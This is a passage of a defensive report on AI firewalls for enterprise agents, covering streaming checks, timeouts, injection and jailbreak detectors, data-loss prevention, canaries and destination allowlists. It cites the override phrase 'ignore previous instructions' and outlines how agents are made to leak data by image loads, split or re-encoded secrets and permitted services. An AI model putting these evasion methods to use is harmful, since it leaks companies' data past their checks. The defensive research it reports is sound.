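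Chat products usually stream their answers, showing words as the model produces them, so the firewall has to judge incomplete text. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the default synchronous mode, the guardrail scans each chunk of text before releasing it. In asynchronous mode, users get the text immediately while the guardrail scans it in the background, and the guardrail blocks only the text that comes after it detects a problem. Asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information. It could also act too late to stop a leak, as Microsoft's safeguard did in SearchLeak, because a browser may load an image as soon as its address appears.

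When a firewall checks a streamed response in small chunks, a web address or an account number could be split between two of them. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the default interval between checks at 50 characters. Larger intervals mean fewer checks and more context for each, but a longer wait. WSO2's gateway lets a rule collect text until there is enough to decide, so the user notices a pause at the start. On some routes, F5's product collects the whole response and returns it in one piece, so the user loses the benefit of streaming.

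Other products don't check streamed answers at all. TrueFoundry's gateway skips its output checks when an answer is streamed, and the company advises turning streaming off for steps whose output leads to a tool call. An agent that streams its answers could pass every test of its input checks even though nothing checks its output.

### When the firewall does not answer

A firewall can be slow, overloaded or broken. If it fails open, traffic continues without inspection. If it fails closed, the traffic stops.

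Copilot Studio waits one second for a verdict. If none arrives, it lets the tool run by default, though an administrator can choose to block it instead. Anthropic's hook also fails open by default, but it waits five seconds, and an administrator can set any limit up to ten. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, its gateway fails closed if any category of content is set to "block", so it blocks the request when the checking model doesn't respond.

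Failing open is understandable in a product that thousands of employees use, but it means any fault in the firewall leaves a gap in protection. Anthropic warns that long conversations can produce requests larger than one megabyte, which some common web servers reject by default. Anthropic treats the rejection as a failure, so in an organisation that fails open, the oversized prompt would reach the model uninspected. Repeated failures also trip a circuit breaker. Anthropic then stops contacting the server and either allows or blocks every request, depending on what the organisation has chosen. It starts testing for recovery after ten minutes.

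A company could reasonably set the firewall to fail open when an agent reads a public web page and fail closed when the agent sends an email or changes a supplier's bank details.

### A time budget for 20 tool calls

Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls, one after another, with a check before and after each call. If the agent waits for the verdict on all 40 checks, the added delay is 40 times as long as one check.

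| Time per check | Added to the task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 seconds | 1.2 seconds | CrowdStrike's own figure for its product |
| 0.5 seconds | 20 seconds | Assumed for a slower check |
| 1 second | 40 seconds | Copilot Studio's limit |
| 5 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds | Anthropic's default limit |

Cankurt's *CrowdStrike Falcon AIDR* reports the fastest figure, the vendor's claim of less than 30 milliseconds. The two limits are the agent's maximum waits, so typical delays should be much shorter. If the model and tools need five seconds per step, a 20-step task takes 100 seconds without a firewall. Another 1.2 seconds would be hard to notice, but another 20 seconds would make the task a fifth longer. Judges are generally slower than small detectors, so a company might use judges only for the riskier calls.

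Rare timeouts can also affect many tasks. If 1% of checks time out, independently of one another, the chance that all 40 checks in a task finish in time is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67%. About a third of tasks would contain at least one timeout. Those tasks would include an uninspected step if the system fails open, or stop partway if it fails closed.

An agent can reduce the number of checks by requesting several tools at once. With Anthropic's hook, 20 calls made one at a time need 41 checks, one before each call and one before each of the model's 21 runs. If the model requests four tools at a time, the same 20 calls need 11 checks, but a single denial then stops all four calls in the group.

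The amount of text to check grows too. Suppose each tool call returns 2,000 words and the server rereads the whole transcript before every run of the model. After 20 calls, the tools will have returned 40,000 words, but the server will have read 420,000 words of tool output. Checking only the new text would avoid this, but could miss an instruction that an attacker had split between two documents.

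### The cost of a component that reads everything

A firewall that reads all AI traffic handles salary questions, contracts, passwords and anything else employees and agents send. Microsoft warns that an outside service connected to Copilot Studio may process and store data outside the customer's region, under policies that differ from Microsoft's. According to its documentation, CrowdStrike's product logs the user's latest message and the conversation history from Copilot Studio, even though it analyses neither. Administrators can choose to log only metadata, which protects privacy but leaves investigators less evidence after an incident.

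Blocking a message doesn't necessarily delete it. When Anthropic's hook denies a message in the Claude chat app, the message stays in the conversation under the app's usual retention rules. Any customer records in it don't reach the model, but they are still on Anthropic's servers.

The firewall is also a new target for attackers. An intruder who took over a gateway could read the traffic, use the gateway's credentials for the models and switch off the blocking. Anthropic's hook requires the checking server to be reachable from the public internet, so Anthropic signs its requests and tells customers to reject unsigned ones. Without that check, an outsider could send the server made-up conversations and learn from its responses what it blocks.

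Keeping the records under the customer's control removes part of the problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced this approach in September for the company's own misuse monitoring, with the data stored in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Customers would still have to protect those records from intruders and decide which of their staff may read them.

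## How injections and jailbreaks are detected in text

Firewalls detect attacks in text mainly with pattern rules, small classifiers, LLM judges, and classifiers that read a model's internal state. These methods need vastly different amounts of computation, so a firewall often runs a light one on all text and a heavier one only on text that looks suspicious. Each method can be used to detect jailbreaks or injections, which are different tasks.

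### Forbidden requests and misplaced instructions

A jailbreak detector looks for forbidden content or intent. When the wholesaler's clerk hides a request for a fake login page in a story about a novelist, the detector has to recognise the request. The model shouldn't write the page for anyone, so it doesn't matter who is asking.

Injections are harder to detect than jailbreaks because the planted instruction may be harmless in itself. A clerk might normally ask an agent to "Send me the list of suppliers", but the same sentence in an invoice is an attempt to steal data. The detector therefore has to decide whether an instruction has any authority where it appears.

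*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) defines an injection as text in a tool output that asks the agent to do something other than what the user requested. An email asking colleagues to bring a laptop to a workshop is harmless because it addresses people, not the agent. A detector that has learned to react to commands may still flag it, and office email contains many commands. Whether text counts as an injection also depends on the user's request. If the user tells the agent to follow the steps in a supplier's returns form, those steps are part of the task.

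The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier that developers can download, had separate labels for jailbreaks and injections. According to Microsoft's catalogue page for that version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, developers typically want to apply only the jailbreak label to user input, so that users can phrase requests freely. Both labels suit third-party content, which shouldn't contain anything that resembles a prompt.

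Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes the current version of the classifier, which has no injection label because Meta found that label "too broad to be useful". The classifier now flags explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not they are harmful or likely to work. This target is clearer, but it probably excludes attacks like EchoLeak, in which an email presented its instructions as an ordinary business request.

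### Pattern rules

A pattern rule describes a string of characters, usually as a regular expression (a compact notation for text patterns). The firewall checks each text against its list of patterns, which requires no language model. If a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" matches, the firewall returns a verdict and the name of the rule. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes an open-source framework, used in production at Meta, that lets any developer who can write a regular expression add a rule. Adding a rule is a quick way to block a known attack.

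Rules do badly when an attacker rewords the attack. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on the text of attacks, without running an agent. The baseline pattern filter took under a millisecond per text but caught very little. The paper's own defence, also called CAITLYN, begins with rules too. In a separate run, those rules alone caught 3.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used simulation of banking, office, chat and travel tasks. They caught 48.4% on the set where they did best, and raised no false alarms. A match is therefore good evidence of an attack, but a text that matches no rule could easily still be one.

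Some filters measure how unusual a text is instead of looking for particular phrases. A common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly, as with the near-gibberish strings that some automated attacks produce. But attackers can also write in plain English, which may not have high perplexity. Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul found in *Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation* that the perplexity of attacks and harmless prompts overlapped almost completely on one dataset.

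### Small classifiers trained on examples

An encoder is a language model that reads a text and produces a score or a label instead of a reply. Developers fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of attacks and harmless text. One such encoder, Prompt Guard 2, comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the models that run agents typically have billions.

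Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so checking a long document takes several steps:

1. The firewall splits the document into windows of up to 512 tokens.
2. The encoder gives each window a score between 0 and 1.
3. The firewall compares the highest score with the threshold.

A 3,000-token contract is split into six windows. If five score below 0.05 and one scores 0.94, the firewall flags the contract because the highest score exceeds the threshold of 0.5. The average score would be below 0.2, so a firewall that used the average would miss the attack.

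But a longer document is more likely to cause a false alarm. If each harmless window has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the six-window contract has about a 6% chance of a false alarm and a 40-window report about 33%. An instruction split across two windows may also look harmless in both. Overlapping the windows makes this less likely but adds more windows to check.

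In Meta's own test on a private set of jailbreaks, the larger model caught 97.5% of English attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard. The smaller model caught 88.7% but was almost five times as fast as the larger one, taking 19 milliseconds per window on a data-centre chip.

That improvement barely shows in AUROC, another common measure. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It rose only from 0.987 to 0.998 between the two versions. A detector with an AUROC close to 1 can therefore miss most attacks at the threshold a company would want to use.

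Results also depend heavily on the test data. Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul, of the security vendor TrendAI, reduced each prompt to two numbers based on its word frequencies. A simple classifier using only those numbers reached about 0.96 for both precision (the share of flagged texts that were attacks) and detection rate, but the researchers acknowledge that the attacks in their dataset may have lacked variety. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that released detectors' false-positive rates on agents' tool outputs ranged from 0% to over 90%. Meta recommends fine-tuning its *Llama Prompt Guard 2* classifier on data from the application it will protect.

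### Judges

A judge's prompt describes what counts as an attack and includes the text to check. It can also include the user's request, which is especially useful for detecting injections. Given both the clerk's request and the invoice, the judge can identify that answering a payment query doesn't require sending anyone the supplier list. A small classifier that is given only the invoice can't make that comparison, so it has to rely on the invoice's wording.

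LlamaFirewall combines Prompt Guard 2 with a judge, Agent Alignment Checks, which checks the agent's reasoning for signs that it is pursuing a goal other than the user's. The judge could catch an injection whose wording looks harmless, but only after the injection has begun to influence the agent. In 2025, Chennabasappa and colleagues described the check as experimental.

Judges are slow, partly because they generate their replies token by token. Liang and colleagues limit CAITLYN's judge to one line containing "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious" and a confidence score. They also start its prompt with the same text each time, so the provider can reuse earlier computation.

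In a comparison with CAITLYN, ordinary judges caught every AgentDojo attack without a false alarm, but they caught only 50.0% of attacks in SafeClawBench and 63.2% in AgentDefense. CAITLYN also caught every AgentDojo attack, and it caught 63.7% and 76.4% in the other two sets, taking 2.1 to 2.5 seconds per inspection. In a second run, which compared CAITLYN's components, the full system caught about 82% in both of those sets but took 5.2 seconds, so its results evidently vary a good deal between runs.

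The judges' decline may be partly due to where the attacks appear. AgentDojo puts its attacks in tool outputs, where instructions to the agent are out of place. SafeClawBench puts them in the user's prompt, where instructions are normal, and the detectors had only the raw text.

CAITLYN's higher detection rate came with more false alarms in one test on working agents, the ASPI benchmark. It blocked 12.9 to 19.4% of harmless conversations, compared with 3.2 to 9.7% for the ordinary judges. These rates are all multiples of about 3.2%, which suggests that the test had only 31 harmless conversations, so the estimates are rough.

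CAITLYN can also write new defences. When an attack gets through, a language model drafts a rule or a judge's prompt, and the system adopts the draft only if it passes tests on known attacks and harmless texts. With this method, unfamiliar attacks on three agents succeeded substantially less often. The tests are less likely to prevent new false alarms if the harmless texts don't resemble the company's own.

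### Checking the prompt and then the response

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak defence that combines language models with a library of past attacks. The defence first compares the user's prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and refuses if the match is close. Otherwise, it compares the prompt with summaries of attack methods from 30 research papers. If the prompt passes both checks, the protected model answers, and a second agent compares the answer with about 900 responses from earlier jailbreaks. When only the second agent catches an attack, the system can add the prompt to its library.

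Chang and colleagues deliberately tested it on three models with weak built-in safeguards. The table gives the results for one of them, ChatGLM3-6B, and the false-positive rates on 1,000 harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4 is Meta's content-safety classifier, and OpenAI Moderation is OpenAI's content filter.

| Defence | Jailbreaks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 93.9% | 1.6% |
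| Llama Guard 4 | 72.0% | 0.1% |
| Prompt Guard (prompts only) | 53.5% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 39.6% | 2.2% |

GuardrailAgent caught the most jailbreaks, but it would raise 160 false alarms on 10,000 harmless prompts, compared with ten for Llama Guard 4. Each baseline ran at its default settings, so the table can't show which defence would catch more at the same false-positive rate. The library also contains prompts from some of the same attack families as the test, which probably helped GuardrailAgent.

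Some of the false alarms came from the library itself. One harmless prompt asking for a debugging exercise for interns resembled a "Coding Mentor" prompt from a public jailbreak collection. The "Coding Mentor" prompt looks harmless too, so removing such prompts from the library might prevent some of these errors.

The response check added little. The prompt check alone detected 93.1% of the jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues also analyzed only the jailbreaks that produced unsafe answers. The prompt check missed 13.7% of these, and the response check caught 15.9% of those misses. The prompt check took 6.8 seconds on average and the response check another 3.6, mostly spent waiting for a remote model. That may be tolerable in a chat window, but it would be a long wait before every tool call.

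### Reading the model's internal state

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads them:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights learned from examples. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant, b. The function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

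The probe adds almost no computation because the model already produces the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a mid-sized model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a small separate model. But only whoever runs the model can read its activations, so a company that uses a hosted model has to rely on the provider's probes, while one that runs an open-weight model can add its own.

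A probe learns whatever separates the attacks from the harmless text in its training data, which may not be the attack itself. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the tool output longer. Kale and Vishwanath gave a classifier only seven numbers describing lengths and position in the conversation, with no access to the wording or the activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to that of probes that read the activations.

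They then tested probes on harmless cases that closely matched the attacks. Some were the same conversations without the injection, and others contained a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. Across six open-weight models, a probe with ordinary training data flagged a median of 59% of the conversations without the injection and 95% of those with the harmless notice. Adding similar cases to the training data cut these figures to 17% and 11%. The retrained probe, which had not been trained on harmless instructions addressed to people, still flagged a third of them, such as the request to bring a laptop.

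The probe trained on the better data caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, up from 91%, with the threshold set on normal traffic. But in applications absent from the training data, the probe at its default threshold flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, down from 89%. A company that connects its agent to a new tool may therefore need to retrain the probe or at least reset its threshold.

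Detecting that an injection is present is also different from detecting that the model obeys it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five ways of reading a model's internal state on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. PIShield, a probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones, did best on attacks that the model ignored, while Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, did best on those it obeyed.

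An overall score can hide this difference. On Google's open-weight model Gemma 4, PIShield had a much higher overall AUROC than Attention Tracker, 0.935 to 0.707. Most of the attacks in that test failed, but on those that succeeded, which matter most to a company, Attention Tracker was ahead, 0.887 to 0.821. Gupta and Tembey adapted the five methods to a common format, so the figures may not reflect how the original versions perform.

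A model may recognise an injection and still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of 634 steps in which Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had read an injection and a probe had flagged it. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. A firewall that acts on the probe's score could intervene at that point.

### Cascades and what they cost

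In a cascade, a cheap check examines everything and passes only suspicious items to an expensive one. The average cost per item is:

cost = c₁ + p × c₂

Here c₁ is the compute used by the first check, c₂ is the compute used by the second, and p is the share of items that the first check escalates. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, built a cascade whose first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, or 57% less than running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the total, so reducing its compute was the obvious next improvement.

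Replacing the first classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, cut the average to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.

The formula also gives the average delay. Suppose a small classifier takes 0.02 seconds, a judge takes 2 seconds, and 5% of texts go to the judge. The average check then takes 0.12 seconds, so an agent that needs 40 checks waits about 5 seconds, compared with 80 if the judge checked every text. A text that reaches the judge still takes about 2 seconds.

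These savings depend on the first stage clearing most of the traffic. CAITLYN instead blocks texts that match its rules and sends the rest to the judge. Most texts are harmless and match no rule, so the judge still processes nearly all of them.

A cascade like Anthropic's can also miss attacks at either stage. If the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5% overall. Designers therefore set the first threshold low and accept more false alarms, because a false alarm there only triggers a second check.

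### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a jailbreak defence that the company later turned into a cascade. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what is allowed, which Anthropic uses to generate artificial training examples. One rule might allow help with chemistry homework but not with making a chemical weapon. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers target requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

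According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Because it checked prompts and answers with separate classifiers, an attacker could define a code in the prompt and have the model answer in that code.

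The replacement, an "exchange classifier", reads the prompt and the answer together while the model is writing the answer. Cunningham and colleagues compared this classifier and the two cascades with their own version of the older design. Paid testers tried to break each system, and a jailbreak counted as serious if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
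|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the final system, a probe scores the conversation continuously and averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. If the average is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The combination works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

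The fall in cost is large and convincing. Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The improvement in security over the earlier cascade is less certain because testers found so few serious jailbreaks in either system. They found one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the earlier one.

Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the system in shadow mode for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. It compares this rate with the first generation's 0.38%, a drop of 87%. The rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table and slightly higher than the two-stage cascade's.

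The cascade design applies to the wholesaler's invoices, but these results don't, because a request for a supplier list contains nothing about weapons. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. The compute such a cascade needs depends on how often the probe mistakes ordinary office instructions for attacks.

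## How outgoing data and its destinations are checked

An attack that gets past the detectors can still fail if the firewall recognises the outgoing data or blocks its destination. The same checks can stop accidental leaks, which contain no attack to detect. Companies used data loss prevention (DLP) on email and file transfers long before they had AI agents, and AI firewalls use most of the same methods.

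### Patterns and checksums

The simplest method looks for data with a fixed form. Most payment card numbers have 16 digits, so a pattern can pick out every run of 16 digits, but many of those runs will be order numbers or parcel codes. The firewall can rule most of them out with the Luhn checksum, which card issuers build into their numbers to catch typing errors:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
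2. If a doubled digit is above 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10.

In the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the digits to double are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which then add up to 8 + 14 = 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, so the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

Whatever the first 15 digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits gives a multiple of 10, so about one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes. If the wholesaler's agent sends an auditor a list of 200 orders with 16-digit numbers, about 20 of them will look like valid card numbers. Checking for the opening digits that card issuers use would remove some of these, but not necessarily all.

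The firewall therefore also needs context. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) give "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" as an example of text that a detector should not flag. They would, however, flag a number that someone calls a card number even if it fails the checksum, because a company may still want to review it.

A pattern can include some context. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) treats a date as a date of birth only when it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth", which leaves the dates of past jobs readable. The rule would miss "she turns 40 on 3 May". Patterns also cannot detect secrets that have no fixed form, such as a planned price cut or the name of a takeover target.

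### Matching the company's own records and documents

A company can also search outgoing text for its own data. To protect a customer table, it runs each value through a hash function, which turns text into a code that is hard to reverse. The firewall stores only these codes. It also hashes the words and numbers in outgoing text and looks for matches, so it detects a real account number but almost never flags a random number of the same length. A rule can require two fields from the same record, such as a surname and an account number, so that a common surname alone doesn't trigger an alarm.

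Hashing gives weak protection to short values. A nine-digit number has only a billion possibilities, so an intruder who stole the hashes could hash every possible number and look for matches. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The list of hashes also needs regular updates, because a new supplier's data isn't protected until the next update.

Document fingerprints do a similar job for contracts and reports. The software hashes overlapping runs of, say, eight words and stores some or all of the hashes. If an outgoing text shares enough of them, it probably contains passages copied from the document. Light editing doesn't prevent a match, because changing one word alters only the eight runs that contain it. But changing one word in every eight alters every run, and a language model that summarises a contract changes far more than that. Fingerprints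 therefore suit attached files better than text an agent has written.

### Models that recognise names and other personal data

An entity-recognition model uses the surrounding words to label names, addresses and other kinds of data, so it can find a name that nobody listed in advance. Yashwant and colleagues, who work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, compared this approach with pattern matching on 100 synthetic CVs containing 900 personal details. Pattern matching, helped by a rule that searched for the applicant's known name, caught 88.9% of the details but missed all 100 referees' names. Three designs that added a model caught all 900.

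The fastest of those three took about 13 milliseconds per CV, compared with about nine seconds for a typical call to the main language model, so speed is a poor reason to leave the model out. The test was easy, though, because every CV had the same layout and the referees shared five names. The researchers also had to write a list of exceptions, because the model mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person.

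Two of the three perfect designs used Presidio, an open-source tool that originated at Microsoft. Presidio did far worse in *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the software company ServiceNow compared five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records. The records were in 25 languages and contained 51 kinds of personal data. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, including health details, criminal offences and dates of birth, and 2% of partial mentions, such as initials or the last four digits of a number. The general language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 74% and 77% of the most sensitive items.

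Presidio's results probably differed between the two tests partly because it had to find different kinds of data in each. Yashwant and colleagues had added their own patterns for street addresses, postcodes and dates of birth, which Presidio did not cover in the form they needed. Companies should therefore test a tool on their own languages and kinds of data.

A detector's measured accuracy can depend on which labels it is scored against. Hsu and Berlin at Cisco built a small model to detect 12 kinds of identifier. They set its thresholds so that each kind raised false alarms on at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations, which means up to 1.2% of conversations could contain a false alarm of some kind. On one public dataset, the model found 92.3% of social security numbers when scored against Cisco's labels, but only 23.7% when scored against the dataset's original labels.

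The model's output was the same in both cases. The original labels include many strings that nothing in the text identifies, such as a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" Two language models reviewed a sample of the disputed items and agreed with Cisco about 70% of the time, so the new labels are probably better but still quite open to dispute. Among the card, social security and tax numbers that both sets of labels marked, the tested model found all of those in English but only about 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu.

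### Planted marker records

A company can add an invented supplier to its database, with an account number that appears nowhere else. Ordinary tasks don't require this record, so if the number appears in an outgoing message, something has probably copied the supplier list. The firewall only has to search for that exact number. False alarms should be rare, although a legitimate export of the whole table would cause one. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) proposes hidden markers as a defence against misuse of language models.

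Markers work best against bulk theft. If a thief takes a random fraction f of the records and the company has planted k markers, the chance of taking at least one is:

chance = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a list contains ten markers, a thief who takes a fifth of it has an 89% chance of taking at least one marker. That chance falls to about 10% if the thief takes 1% of the list. A theft aimed at one named supplier would include no markers.

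### How information gets past content inspection

An agent can reword a text while keeping the information. "Our largest supplier gives us 30% off until March" contains no account number, personal name or copied passage, but it may be the most valuable fact in the contract. A judge could recognise it if the company had described which commercial terms were confidential. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of an agent asking a weather service about "Memorial Sloan Kettering", a cancer hospital in New York. The request suggests a diagnosis without containing an ordinary identifier.

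Re-encoding hides data from every method that looks for particular characters. A firewall can decode common formats before it inspects a text, but it can't recognize every format, and it can't read encrypted data without the key. If the data is split across several messages, each may contain too little to match anything. The firewall can keep earlier messages and inspect them together, but this takes more storage and still fails if the pieces leave by routes it doesn't monitor. Li and Xu tested their own tool, which included a decoding step, against ten ways of disguising data. It raised an alert for nine and missed only the data split between fields.

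Splitting a secret into pieces also makes its theft less reliable. In *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), researchers at eBay planted instructions in web pages that an agent had been asked to summarise. When the agent was told to send a secret whole, at least one request reached the attacker's server in 97 to 100% of runs, depending on the set-up. When it was told to send the secret in four pieces, this happened in 60 to 90% of runs. The agent ran on a small model, and a more capable one might manage the extra steps better.

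In 95% of the successful attacks, the secret left only through web requests, and the answer shown to the user looked harmless. A company that checked only its agents' answers would have missed nearly all of the leaks.

### Measurements on AI traffic

Li and Xu ran three widely used tools for detecting sensitive data on 73 agent tool calls from a benchmark they had built. Presidio flagged an average of 4.70 items per call, Google Cloud DLP 4.42 and Amazon Comprehend 3.30. Li and Xu's own tool flagged 6.30. These figures count what each tool flagged, so they don't show what share of the sensitive items it found. The true number of sensitive items is also uncertain. On a sample of 35 calls, Li and Xu had labelled 3.4 items per call, while two language models labelled 5.3 and 7.6. Li and Xu's tool also flagged something in 4 of 20 harmless scenarios.

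Figures from live traffic have other gaps. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* cites data from Cyberhaven, which sells data protection software, on seven million workers. Of the data these workers submitted to AI tools, 34.8% was classified as sensitive, but the figure doesn't show how often the classification was wrong. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, describe PayPal's AI gateway, which handles roughly 200 billion tokens a day. For uses that need it, the gateway applies DLP with patterns and an in-house model. They acknowledge that its accuracy varies by type of data but publish no detection rate.

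None of these is an independent test of a commercial DLP product on a company's real AI traffic. The ServiceNow comparison comes closer because it tested other organisations' detectors, but it used synthetic records and no agents. A test plan from the laboratory SecureIQLab, *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), includes planted marker values, card numbers and harmless 16-digit numbers, but excludes standalone firewalls for agents and MCP.

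### Redaction and reversible tokenisation

When a firewall finds sensitive data, it can remove the data and let the rest of the message through. Redaction does this permanently, for example by replacing a date of birth with a blank. Without the data, the model may be unable to do its task. Sasidharan and colleagues point out that a model can't apply an age rule to a masked date. The wholesaler's agent couldn't add up invoices if the firewall had masked the amounts.

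Reversible tokenisation replaces each value with a stand-in and keeps a table for restoring it later. (These tokens have nothing to do with the word fragments that models process.) A typical exchange with an outside model has four steps:

1. The firewall replaces "Greta Fontaine" with "PERSON_2" and records the pair in its table.
2. The model receives the text with the stand-in.
3. The model writes an answer about PERSON_2.
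4. The firewall puts the real name back before the user reads the answer.

Numbered stand-ins let the model tell people apart, which a single "REDACTED" label would not. But the software that Yashwant and colleagues tested gives "Andre Kowalczyk" and "Andre" different numbers, so a model could mistake one person for two. PayPal's gateway can instead use realistic substitutes in the same format, such as one date for another. This gives the model the right kind of value to work with, although calculations based on a substitute date may be wrong.

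Replacing names with placeholders harms some tasks more than others. A model can draft a polite reply to PERSON_2 without knowing the real name. But *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a severe drop in performance on a benchmark where models have to combine information from several retrieved documents, probably because the names help to connect the documents. An agent that looks up a supplier on the web would have a similar problem, because it can't find the supplier by searching for a placeholder.

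The stand-ins also leave a good deal of information in the text. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) warns that indirect identifiers may remain, such as a job title that only one person holds. In *Ask Without Telling* (2026), researchers replaced the sensitive values in requests to a cloud model and tested whether the model could still infer the purpose of the task. Its first guess was right 93 to 99% of the time, almost the same as with the original text.

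Agents make it riskier to restore real values, because their tools often need them. An email to PERSON_2, for example, won't arrive unless something restores the address. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) therefore restores values only at authorised points, such as just before an approved tool runs, and keeps the table that links placeholders to real values out of prompts and ordinary logs. Anyone who obtains the table can still recover the data.

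The firewall has to check an email's recipient before it replaces stand-ins with the real values. If a hidden instruction makes the agent email a list of stand-ins to a fraudster, the list is almost worthless unless the firewall restores the real values as the email leaves.

### Rules about destinations

A destination rule checks the address an agent is sending data to against a list. It doesn't examine the data, so the result is the same whether the agent sends a whole spreadsheet, a paraphrase or an encoded fragment. Lan and colleagues compared a rule that permitted four domains with attempts to make the model ignore planted instructions. Each row of the table covers 30 runs.

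| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% |
| Warning and tags together | 57% |
| List of permitted domains | 0% |

The last result was almost certain in advance because the attacker's domain was not on the list, but it illustrates the rule's main advantage, which is that it works even when the model has been completely fooled. The researchers also tried filters that look for words such as "password" or for random-looking strings. Nothing got out, but these results are hard to interpret because the agent also attempted far fewer requests, which a filter that only blocks requests shouldn't cause.

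A company can also limit the agent's email tool to known suppliers and its web tool to a few sites. The program that displays answers can show image addresses as plain text, so that images don't load automatically, and can remove links to unknown sites. If the agent writes and runs code, the company can isolate the network so that the code can reach the internet only through a proxy that enforces the list of approved destinations. The proxy should also handle DNS lookups, because a lookup alone can carry data out.

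These rules fail when a permitted service can pass data on to an attacker. EchoLeak and SearchLeak sent data out this way, through Teams and Bing. The company and the attacker may also both have accounts on the same file-sharing site, and a rule that checks only the domain would allow uploads to either account. Lan and colleagues add that attackers can break into a permitted site, or use a page on it that redirects visitors elsewhere. A company can reduce these risks by permitting only specific hosts and accounts, checking every redirect, and blocking services that fetch arbitrary addresses. Each restriction also increases the chance of stopping legitimate work, such as a reply to a new supplier.

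### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

AI providers control some routes for outgoing data that their customers can't. In 2026 OpenAI introduced an optional ChatGPT setting that blocks or restricts many of these routes. Willison (2026) reported on 5 June that OpenAI was rolling it out to personal accounts, including free ones, and thought it looked "really good".

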